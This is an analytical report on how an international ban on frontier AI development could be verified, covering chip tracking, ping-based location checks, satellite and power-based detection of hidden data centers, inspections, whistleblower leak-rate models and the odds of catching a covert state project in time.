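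A dishonest government could leave smuggled chips out of its declaration. Official sales records might still list them in another country, so the import figures would not contradict the declaration. Inspectors would have to work backwards from cases like Megaspeed's, and some of the companies involved might no longer exist. The longer smuggling continues before a ban, the more cases inspectors will have to trace.

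### Checking where a chip is

Governments could reduce the problem by recording where chips are before a ban begins. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and electronic methods of estimating a chip's location. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met its four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

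In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip must be nearby:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server sends a chip a message and gets the reply 5 thousandths of a second later, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. Network delays make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the test works best with several servers in different places. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that adding such a system through software alone looked feasible and relatively cheap.

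The CSET researchers compared the two qualifying methods, physical inspections and pings, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Pings still have serious limitations, according to Feldgoise, and the researchers recommend supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. They expect location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but say nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter.

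Location checks would be less useful for finding a covert project than for enforcing export controls. BIS mostly needs to know whether a chip is in a forbidden country, so an error of a few hundred kilometres often won't matter, but an inspector enforcing a ban needs to know which building it is in. A chip that never connects to the network also can't respond to a location check. Inspectors would notice the missing response, but the chip might equally be broken or in storage, and they would still have to find it.

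No American law yet requires these checks, but the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make location verification compulsory for exported AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bill as a response to the limits of what BIS can do with its present resources. The Commerce Department has said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries will need licences, with an exception for some US-based companies, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

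A location requirement for exports would also leave out chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. China would have to rely on American declarations for those chips or negotiate a system that covered both countries. If the two governments started such a system before a ban gave chip owners a reason to hide chips, inspectors could later check the first declarations against its records.

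## How large a hidden data center can be detected?

When chip records have gaps, inspectors have to look for the buildings where the missing chips might be running. If nobody is trying to hide it, an AI data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more is usually recognisable in satellite images. The smaller the site, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building, and one with 100 chips has no distinctive outward sign. But outsiders can't rule out that a government is hiding a site with tens of thousands of chips.

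### What each method picks up

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the owner has to remove. Koopmanschap and Barten identify cooling equipment as the key feature that distinguishes data centers from other buildings. It usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers combine such photographs with permits and company statements to study AI data centers they already know about. They buy high-resolution images from commercial suppliers and can order new ones, so this work no longer requires government satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes two cases, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, Tennessee, where images contradicted the owner's account.

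An infrared image can show whether the cooling equipment visible in an ordinary photograph is running. In December 2025 the British satellite company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a large bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. The company said the image made clear which parts of the site were active, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu sells these images and chose one of the largest data centers in the United States, so the example doesn't show how well the method works on small sites. Heat alone also doesn't reveal whether a site is mining bitcoin or training AI, since both produce a lot of it.

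Electricity records can also help reveal a data center, because its consumption is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much more power by day than at night. But bitcoin mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges, smelters and paper mills also use a lot of power around the clock. American officials have identified 137 US cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. An inspector with a list of such users would still have to work out what each one was doing.

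Only some of these methods work without the target state's consent, a distinction Wasil and colleagues also use to classify verification methods. Any country that has satellites, or the money to buy images, can photograph another country's territory. Aircraft and drones take much sharper pictures, from more angles, but the target state can keep them out of its airspace. Electricity records are available only if the utilities cooperate, and a cheating government could tell them not to. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country. They also expect intercepted communications to be of little use, because a training run's distinctive data traffic stays on the site's internal network.

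The MIRI draft gives satellites some legal protection. Scher and colleagues borrowed the wording from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring. The draft also forbids deliberate concealment that would impede this monitoring, so a state that disguised an AI site would break the agreement even if the work inside were permitted.

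### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the outward signs of a data center fade as it gets smaller. The table summarises their findings for a site whose owner makes no effort to hide it. The last column is based on the assumptions used earlier for training runs: H100s at 40% utilisation for 100 days.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Detectable if not concealed? | Possible training in 100 days |
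|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Yes | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Much harder | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign | 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents would stand out because it would have a row of tall cooling towers beside a small building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Owners rarely install cooling towers for less than 5 to 10 megawatts, because it isn't economical.

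A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or the ground. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices also have them. A site with 100 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of packaged air-conditioning units found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Inspectors would also have to rule out more innocent sites if the hidden site were smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many corporate and Chinese sites. For those above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. These figures include only known data centers, and millions of other businesses in the United States use about as much electricity as a site with 100 H100s.

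Satellites and power records can fail for different reasons, so using both is better than using either alone. A data center that looks like a warehouse may still use far more electricity than a warehouse would. Combining the two methods helps most at around 10 megawatts, where the list of heavy users is short enough to check.

In 100 days, a data center of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect could perform 34 times as much computation as the strictest proposed limit allows (10^24 FLOP), but only about 7% of the compute used to train Grok 4. Satellite searches are therefore much better suited to enforcing a limit near 10^27 FLOP than one of 10^24 FLOP.

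This advantage will shrink as chips become more efficient, because satellites detect a site's cooling rather than its computation. If newer hardware uses under 0.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, as Epoch AI projects, a 10-megawatt site could hold more than 33,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days they could do almost a quarter of the Grok 4 training run. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the compute that fits into 10 megawatts would grow tenfold in about five years. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient AI chips.

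### One experiment with four misses

The 10-megawatt limit rests partly on the capacity at which large cooling towers become economical and partly on one small experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested whether a program that classifies satellite images could recognise data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. The four it missed had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. A note in Clymer's results describes the smallest as a small university cluster.

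Four misses are too few to show where detection starts to fail. The largest data center missed was 3.2 megawatts, and the sample contained none between that and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's performance might drop anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large data centers it recognised. If there were 20 and it recognised them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%.

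They give no false alarm rate either, and a search of a whole country would depend on it. If inspectors ran a classifier on a million buildings and it wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have 10,000 false leads. The test also had to use known data centers, which are probably easier to recognise than disguised sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but doesn't establish the size of the smallest detectable site. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods that public researchers don't know about.

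In practice, public researchers overlook much larger sites, because knowing where to point the satellite is harder than recognising a data center in a photograph. Epoch AI starts with public reports and then looks for images. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI expects to miss some data centers because no news report, rumour or database mentions them. It adds that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI compute. A government could systematically search its rival's whole territory rather than start from public reports, but then the false alarm rate would matter much more.

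### When someone is hiding the site

Active concealment makes all these estimates less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal but don't claim it would be impossible. They also say researchers have barely investigated what a determined state could achieve.

Chip counts suggest a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. If researchers traced most of the chips that still have no named owner, about a million might remain unaccounted for, and no hidden cluster could be larger than that. This isn't very reassuring, because a million H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest proposed compute limit, in about a month.

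Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about detection. They call data centers with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably "relatively easy". They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult only below 100. But the earlier report, which Scher wrote with Thiergart, says that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it already had them.

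These judgements seem to conflict because they concern different violators. In the more optimistic one, the government is helping with the search. It can examine sales records, order owners to report their chips and send police into a building, so it doesn't have to recognise the site from above. If the government itself is hiding the chips, foreign agencies would have to rely on satellites, spies and insiders. A company with 1,000 illegal chips might well be easier to find than a state with 10,000.

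For years, analysts failed to recognise Syria's reactor at Al Kibar in satellite photographs because the building looked abandoned. A large AI data center should be easier to notice because it needs so much cooling, but analysts might still miss it among many legitimate industrial sites.

Scher and colleagues also consider enforcing the chip register in stages, based on what inspectors can find. Owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents might have to declare them within 10 days, and owners of more than 10,000 within the next 30. Intelligence agencies could improve their search methods in the meantime, but cheats would have more time to hide smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues compare this with the 1963 treaty on nuclear testing, which left underground tests legal because they were hard to detect. A compute ban could make the same compromise by setting its threshold no lower than inspectors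 could enforce, but this would leave a smaller margin of safety.

### Under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) investigates whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Underwater data centers are sealed capsules cooled by seawater, and the few that exist are small. Microsoft ran one off the Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020, with 864 servers that drew 240 kilowatts. It formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander opened a partly submerged site near Shanghai in May 2026, running at 2.3 megawatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 megawatts, at least 65 times as much as the Shanghai site.

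Teague and colleagues reviewed the existing projects and then estimated what a much larger one would need and how much heat and sound it would give off. They found that electricity and cooling would be manageable. The main obstacle is maintenance, because large training runs depend on technicians who can replace faulty parts and reseat connections by hand. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour.

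Microsoft's underwater servers failed only about an eighth as often as comparable servers on land, but nobody could repair a failed server until the whole capsule was raised. Some of the most troublesome faults in AI clusters also occur in the optical connections, which a sealed capsule doesn't protect in the same way. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich and determined state could manage such a training run, and that it would face heavy costs and delays.

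A finished underwater data center would be hard to detect. By one calculation, its heat would probably not show at the surface except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might pick up its electrical equipment from roughly 5 to 20 kilometres away, but they would usually have to be inside the suspected state's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms make similar sounds, so picking up the sound would be weak evidence of a data center. The estimated range is also very rough, because the equipment could be 15 decibels louder or quieter than assumed, a factor of about 30 in sound power either way.

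Building the site would attract much more attention. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and fewer can lay the power cables this project would need. Satellites can follow those ships and watch the few shipyards able to make the capsules. Repairs would probably keep bringing vessels back to the same place. Teague and colleagues therefore consider the sea an unlikely hiding place, and a much harder one than land. The larger worry about a ban, that data centers could be hidden in ordinary buildings, remains.

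### Should inspectors look for buildings or chips?

Scher and Thiergart doubt that any search would reliably reveal the data centers that matter, so they think inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, which they consider too little to stand out. They therefore disagree with Wasil and colleagues' suggestion that electricity use could expose secret data centers, at least if a state divided its project among several sites.

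Their second argument is that a search for data centers would include too many that aren't used for AI. By an estimate they cite, more than 80% of the electricity that data centers used in 2024 went to uses other than AI. AI's share has probably grown since, but inspectors would still have to visit hundreds or thousands of irrelevant buildings, some of which run classified government networks. Inspectors who tracked chips could concentrate on the hardware that the agreement restricts. They could start at the factories that make the main components, of which there are fewer than 20.

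The argument is persuasive for new chips but much less so for those already in use, because even a 1% error in counting them could leave about 450,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for. Searching for buildings can limit how many of the missing chips are running in one place, though it can't account for all of them. If inspectors could find every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, the missing 450,000 would have to be spread across at least 45 sites to stay hidden.

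The two methods therefore work best together, and Scher and Thiergart recommend using both. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search for hidden sites the weakest part of enforcement, but they don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on it, since tracking and monitoring chips may be easier to improve.

Neither satellite images nor a list of suspicious buildings would reveal undeclared chips inside a declared data center. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore also recommends inspecting declared sites for undeclared items. Inspectors could also compare a data center with its building plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking data center suppliers too, since these buildings contain many specialised parts besides the chips.

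### Training spread over many small sites

Developers can divide a training run among several sites and combine the results over a network. The MIRI draft already prohibited secret runs of this kind, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the draft's original definition of a covered cluster, the smallest group of chips that an owner must register, left a loophole in enforcement.

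The original definition limited computing power to that of 16 H100s. In April 2026 MIRI also limited the chips' total memory to that of 16 H100s. It found that this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and that the violator would need five times as many sites. These results come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger networks than anyone has tried. MIRI announced them before publishing the full report, so outside researchers could not yet check the assumptions.

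Doubling the cost might not deter a rich state. The increase in the number of sites is probably more important, because inspectors need to find only one of them to learn that the project exists. If they have the same independent chance of finding each site, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − chance of finding each)^(number of sites).

If, for illustration, inspectors had an independent 1% chance of finding each site, they would have an 18% chance of finding at least one of 20 sites and a 63% chance of finding at least one of 100. In practice, the chances wouldn't be fully independent, because whatever hid one site might also hide the others. Still, dividing a project into smaller parts doesn't make it steadily safer for the violator, because although each part is harder to recognise, there are more parts to find and more people who could report the project.

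After finding one site, inspectors would also have to trace it to the others. Without evidence connecting it to the rest of the network, a small group of chips might look like a minor or accidental breach. MIRI hopes that an inspection might turn up such evidence, but acknowledges that a violator could make this difficult.

### What an inspection adds

Satellite images and electricity records can give inspectors a list of suspicious buildings, but someone usually has to go inside to find out what they contain. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, images and public information are likely to be most useful in combination with such inspections. A visit can also end a false alarm, as one largely did in 1999 when an American team found empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri.

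Under the MIRI draft, any member can request a challenge inspection if it has credible information about dangerous AI activities. Once the Executive Council approves the request, the inspected state must open the site within 24 hours. During that time, officials from a member state may watch the site and inspect any people or vehicles that leave. This should make it harder to drive equipment out of the back, as Iraq did in 1991, if the officials arrive in time.

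The process could also give a violator more than a day's warning. A government with a concern can first ask the other side for an explanation, and the other side has five days to respond. Asking might clear up a misunderstanding, but it would also reveal which site had attracted suspicion. The requesting state and the inspected state must both approve the inspectors, so the draft calls for lists of acceptable people in advance.

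The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, though the council can change the limit. That might be enough for large sites, because satellites and intelligence reports could narrow the search to a few candidates, but it would be far too few for small ones. If a country had 1,000 buildings that might each contain a 1-megawatt AI data center, inspectors would need 50 years to visit them all. MIRI's April article says the United States and China could also carry out random inspections, but the draft allows only challenge inspections, and only when there is credible information. Random inspections would be useful against small sites, because a violator could not avoid them just by making a site look ordinary.

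The biggest weakness is still the veto that the United States and China would hold over inspections of their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes challenge inspections much harder to block, because they go ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop them. An AI agreement with the same rule and a larger council could prevent a great power from vetoing an inspection alone. The power could still refuse to let the inspectors in. Other governments would probably take that as a sign of guilt, but they could be wrong. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years after it had destroyed its weapons.

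## Would the people involved keep the secret?

A small AI data center looks like any other commercial building from above, but the people who work there may know what it is for. How much enforcers of a ban could rely on leaks depends largely on how many people a secret project needs. A project with tens of thousands of staff would probably leak within a decade or so, while one with a few hundred might stay secret much longer. AI is making small projects more realistic because it now does part of the researchers' work.

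### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that faking the Moon landings, for example, would have taken too many people to stay hidden. His model gives every person the same small chance, p, of revealing the secret in any year, on purpose or by accident, and assumes that one leak is enough. With N people, the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as a constant yearly rate of exposure, so after t years

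chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals: PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. For each case he took the number of staff and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then. PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, gave the lowest value of p, about 4 in a million, or one leak for every 245,000 person-years of work.

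For 1,000 people, the yearly rate is then about 0.0041, so the chance of exposure over five years is 1 − exp(−5 × 0.0041), or about 2%. For 10,000 people, the yearly rate is about 0.040 and the five-year chance is 18%.

Grimes used the lowest leak rate to be generous to the conspirators. The FBI case, which involved 500 people over six years, gave a rate 60 times as high. The table applies both rates to groups of different sizes.

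| People in the project | Exposed within five years, PRISM rate | Exposed within five years, FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |
| 40,000 | 53% | 99% |

For a project of 300 to 1,000 people, a plausible size for an AI project, the two answers differ by a factor of 30 to 50. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing large projects with small ones than for predicting what would happen to either.

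### Trying it on Biopreparat

Biopreparat is a rough test of the formula in a country far more secretive than the United States. It employed 40,000 people by Alibek's count and ran for roughly 16 years before Pasechnik defected. At the PRISM rate, the chance of exposure in that time is 1 − exp(−16 × 0.151), or about 91%.

The defection fits the prediction, but one case is weak evidence. At the same rate, Biopreparat had an even chance of being exposed within five years, yet it stayed secret for more than three times as long. The FBI rate fits much worse, because it implies that 40,000 people would have about one chance in nine million of keeping a secret for 16 years.

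The result also depends on who is counted. Most of the 40,000 could not have described the whole violation. Counting only the 9,000 scientists and engineers lowers the result from 91% to 44%.

At the other extreme, a secret kept by the 300 people in South Africa's bomb programme would have had only about a 1% chance of exposure in ten years. No member of that group is known to have given the programme away, but people outside a secret project can also reveal it. The Soviet spy Dieter Gerhardt knew something about the South African programme, and two employees at another Armscor plant guessed its purpose and talked.

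### What the critics say about the leak rate

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that Grimes's model uses only three cases, all of which came to light. Nobody can count the secrets that people have kept, so a leak rate based on exposed ones may be too high.

Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole organisations instead of the people who knew the secret. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case were the NSA's entire staff. If only 1,000 of them had known about the programme, the same calculation would give a leak rate 30 times as high. Grimes acknowledged both problems and deliberately chose large staff numbers to keep the estimated leak rate low. At least in an open country, the PRISM rate is therefore probably too low for a small AI project in which most staff know what they are building.

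Another philosopher, M Dentith, points out that the people who exposed these scandals were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, revealed fraud at the FBI laboratory but had taken no part in it. Hagen replies that the whistleblowers did at least work for the institutions involved. This is mildly encouraging for an AI inspectorate, because a useful witness could be a colleague who did nothing wrong and has less to lose by talking.

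Readers also found a mathematical error, which they discussed in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016). The original formula gave wrong results when the number of conspirators changed over time. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced it with one that adds up the changing yearly rates. The calculations above assume a constant number of conspirators, so the error does not affect them.

The leak rate can also change as organisations learn from past leaks. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA began monitoring its staff for unusual behaviour and requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* A secret AI project could adopt such precautions from the start.

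### Leaks that the public never hears about

Grimes assumes that any leak ends a conspiracy, but Hagen gives examples of leaks that changed little. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also tried to raise the alarm. The surveillance became an accepted fact only when Snowden produced documents. An informant from a secret AI project might also struggle to be believed, especially since governments remember believing Curveball's invented story about Iraq.

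However, a ban only needs another government to find out about a secret project, which can happen without any scandal. The CIA and MI6, for example, followed A. Q. Khan's network for years without the public knowing. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats and AI, points out that the best spies may never be found and that organisations therefore underestimate how many they have. Grimes's data contain no secret leaks to governments, so his rates may understate the chance that a rival government would learn of a project.

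### Rewards, protection and interviews

Most plans for an AI agreement try to make leaks more likely. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that five include whistleblower protection, four include interviews or human intelligence, and two include monitoring where researchers work.

The usual model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Wasil and colleagues describe three people who reported that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million, and the three received $83 million.

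The SEC's whistleblower awards would be hard to copy for an AI ban. They depend on penalties that the SEC can collect, but nobody could count on collecting a fine from a great power that had cheated, so other members would have to pay the rewards themselves. Money is also little use to someone who cannot leave the country or whose family would suffer, which is why Scher suggests offering asylum to relatives as well.

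Large rewards would attract false stories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests paying only when inspectors can independently confirm an allegation. This would have screened out Curveball, though it would delay payment to honest informants whose claims were hard to check.

Interviews could produce evidence even if no one means to reveal anything, because people who have agreed on a lie may contradict each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher would extend interviews to leading AI researchers and officials, perhaps with someone from their own country overseeing the interviews to prevent misconduct. In a dictatorship, that person's presence could frighten the witness into silence.

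Lie detectors would not solve this. The CIA and the NSA use them on all their staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even weak signals could prompt further investigation, and he favors funding research into better methods, but Baker and colleagues recommend against developing more reliable lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

Scher also proposes that national leaders declare publicly that working on a secret AI project is a serious offence, even under orders. In 1973, the CIA's director set a precedent by telling all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. A leader who planned to cheat could easily make such a declaration, but might hesitate because it would give a reluctant engineer a legitimate reason to refuse an order or report it.

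### In a state that punishes disclosure

*Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if leaving it does members little harm and brings them large rewards. By this measure, the same project would be much less likely to leak in a police state than in a democracy. Pasechnik, Alibek and Hussein Kamel all left their countries before telling foreigners what they knew. A state that barred its AI researchers from going abroad would prevent most of them from doing the same.

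Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews to look for ways around such controls. Because ordinary encrypted messaging would not protect someone whose computer the state had tampered with or whose screen was on camera, they propose that each state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that foreign inspectors have secured. All of these employees would go, whether or not they had anything to report, and every visit would last the same amount of time, so the state could not tell who had talked.

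In the office, employees could privately check what the state had declared about their own work. Some might notice a false statement without knowing that a secret project existed. Inspectors would compare the list of visitors with publication records and social media, and test whether the visitors had the knowledge their jobs required. Any impostors the state sent would also have a private chance to reveal the deception.

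The scheme would probably work best at declared sites, where inspectors would know roughly who should turn up. The staff of an undeclared site might never be sent. Baker and colleagues also concede that a state might divide up knowledge so well, and choose such loyal people, that everyone involved would lie. They call the reliability of all these methods unclear, and Biopreparat's history supports their caution.

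Inspectors could reach some specialists more easily than others. A state that wanted to defeat monitoring devices on its chips would probably need hardware security experts. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students, and only a handful of groups that are very good at finding weaknesses. Another estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious researchers. Inspectors could plausibly identify most of these people and offer each a confidential interview.

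If a state refused to cooperate at all, foreign governments could still recruit informants, as they did during the Cold War. Only a few countries do this well, so the others would have to decide whether to trust what the United States and China said about each other.

### When researchers disappear

Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. Many of the best known publish papers, speak at conferences and move between companies, so colleagues would notice if a large group of them vanished.

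A halt in publication has exposed secret research before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

Under an AI ban, it would be harder to interpret when a researcher stops publishing. Thousands of researchers would lose their jobs at about the same time, and many would stop publishing because their subject had become illegal. If inspectors followed 20,000 people and could not confirm what 5% of them were doing, that would leave 1,000 people unaccounted for. This is more than three times the staff of a 300-person project, and most or all of the 1,000 might be innocent. A list of where researchers worked before the ban would help, as would looking for groups with complementary skills who disappeared together.

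Researchers could work on a forbidden project without disappearing if they kept their jobs at a permitted AI company and did the work there. From outside, they would look much the same as before, like the biologists at Biopreparat's civilian institutes.

Even so, inspectors would need to watch people, because some research leaves almost no other trace. Scher cites a finding by Peter Barnett that developers created about half the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known search could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers trying to reach the frontier would eventually need more chips.

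Scher guesses that criminalizing this research would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its previous level. Scher calls the figure speculative, and it should apply mainly to companies and independent researchers, because people working on a government's own project would have less reason to fear prosecution.

Monitoring researchers also carries risks even if it works. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could misuse a system for tracking them. Monitoring might also deter people from volunteering information.

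### Fewer people to keep quiet

Before AI could do much of the work, developing a leading model took hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in the technical reports for three such models.

| Model | Core contributors | All listed contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies define contributors differently. Their lists probably leave out many people who would know about a secret project, such as those who build and maintain its data center. Suppliers, accountants and the officials who approved the project might know too.

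By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. People still play an important part, but Scher, writing in June, expects the balance to shift substantially within several years. AI might be doing much or all of the research by the time an agreement took effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable enough model, but few or no human researchers.

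If, for example, AI let a project the size of GPT-4's manage with 30 people instead of 287, the chance of exposure within five years would fall from 29% to about 4% at the FBI leak rate. The real reduction in staff could be much smaller. Laboratories may use AI to do more research with the same people, so we can't infer from AI's share of the work how many staff a secret project could do without.

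The project would also need a copy of a model that could do the research. Scher therefore proposes stopping developers from training such models, or at least stopping the models from spreading. Preventing their training is becoming difficult because AI already does part of this research. Preventing their spread depends on companies protecting their models from theft, and Scher doubts their security could withstand a well-resourced state.

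Inspectors could require registered data centers to screen their models' activity and block forbidden research. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could rely on this screening only if nearly all clusters were registered. Baker and colleagues suggest training AIs that do engineering work to refuse illegal tasks and report them. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report it.

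Automation would do less to shrink the workforce at a large site. Electricians, builders and technicians would still have to install the chips and keep them running, and Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests that a training run on thousands of chips needs frequent repairs. At a site with 300 chips, a few trusted people might do all of this work. Human sources, like satellites, are therefore a stronger safeguard for a high compute threshold than for a low one.

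Even a very small project would need someone in charge, and some of the most valuable past informants, including Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel, held senior posts. AI would probably replace junior programmers long before it replaced people in such posts.

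## Would a secret project be caught before it mattered?

Other governments would probably catch a covert project in time if it needed hundreds of thousands of chips for many years, but probably not if it needed only a few hundred chips or a few months. In the most detailed published analysis, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a large covert project would have about a 10% chance of secretly building AI better than top human experts before 2040. But that estimate is for an agreement that lets legal AI development continue. If a ban stopped all legal progress, a covert project would have less catching up to do.

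### Combining imperfect methods

Satellites, chip records, informants and inspections can each miss a covert project. Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, since one method can catch what another misses. How well this works depends on whether the methods tend to miss the same projects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that intelligence agencies have a 30% chance of finding a project in any one year, chip accounting has a 20% chance and informants have a 20% chance. If the three methods are independent, then

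chance that all three miss it = 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45,

so the chance that at least one finds it is about 55% a year. But the two weaker methods might only ever find projects that the agencies would have found anyway. In that case they add nothing, and the chance stays at 30%.

A police state could make several detection methods fail together, because the same government controls the utilities, the borders and the airspace. It would have much less control over evidence from outside its borders, such as TSMC's sales records or a foreign dealer's emails. Detection methods can also help each other, which could make the combined chance of detection higher than if they were independent. Analysts might use a gap in chip records to decide which company to watch, and inspectors might use a satellite photograph to decide which building to visit.

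Compounding an average yearly detection rate can overstate the chance of finding a covert project over several years. At 30% a year, the chance of finding a project within five years is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, but only if projects that stay hidden still have a 30% chance of being found the next year. Suppose instead that half of all covert projects are careless, with a 55% chance of discovery each year, and half are careful, with a 5% chance. The average in the first year is still 30%, but the five-year chance falls to about 60%. Almost every project still hidden after five years is a careful one, so the chance of finding it in the sixth year is only about 6%.

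The table shows how much the chance of catching a project in time depends on how long the project takes. It assumes a constant yearly chance of discovery, which overstates the inspectors' chances for the reason just given. Only the 7% column is based on history. A constant 7% chance each year gives a median delay of about ten years before discovery, which is how long outsiders typically took to confirm the secret weapons programmes compared earlier.

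| Time the project needs | Found before it finishes, at 7% a year | At 30% a year | At 55% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2% | 11% | 23% |
| 1 year | 7% | 30% | 55% |
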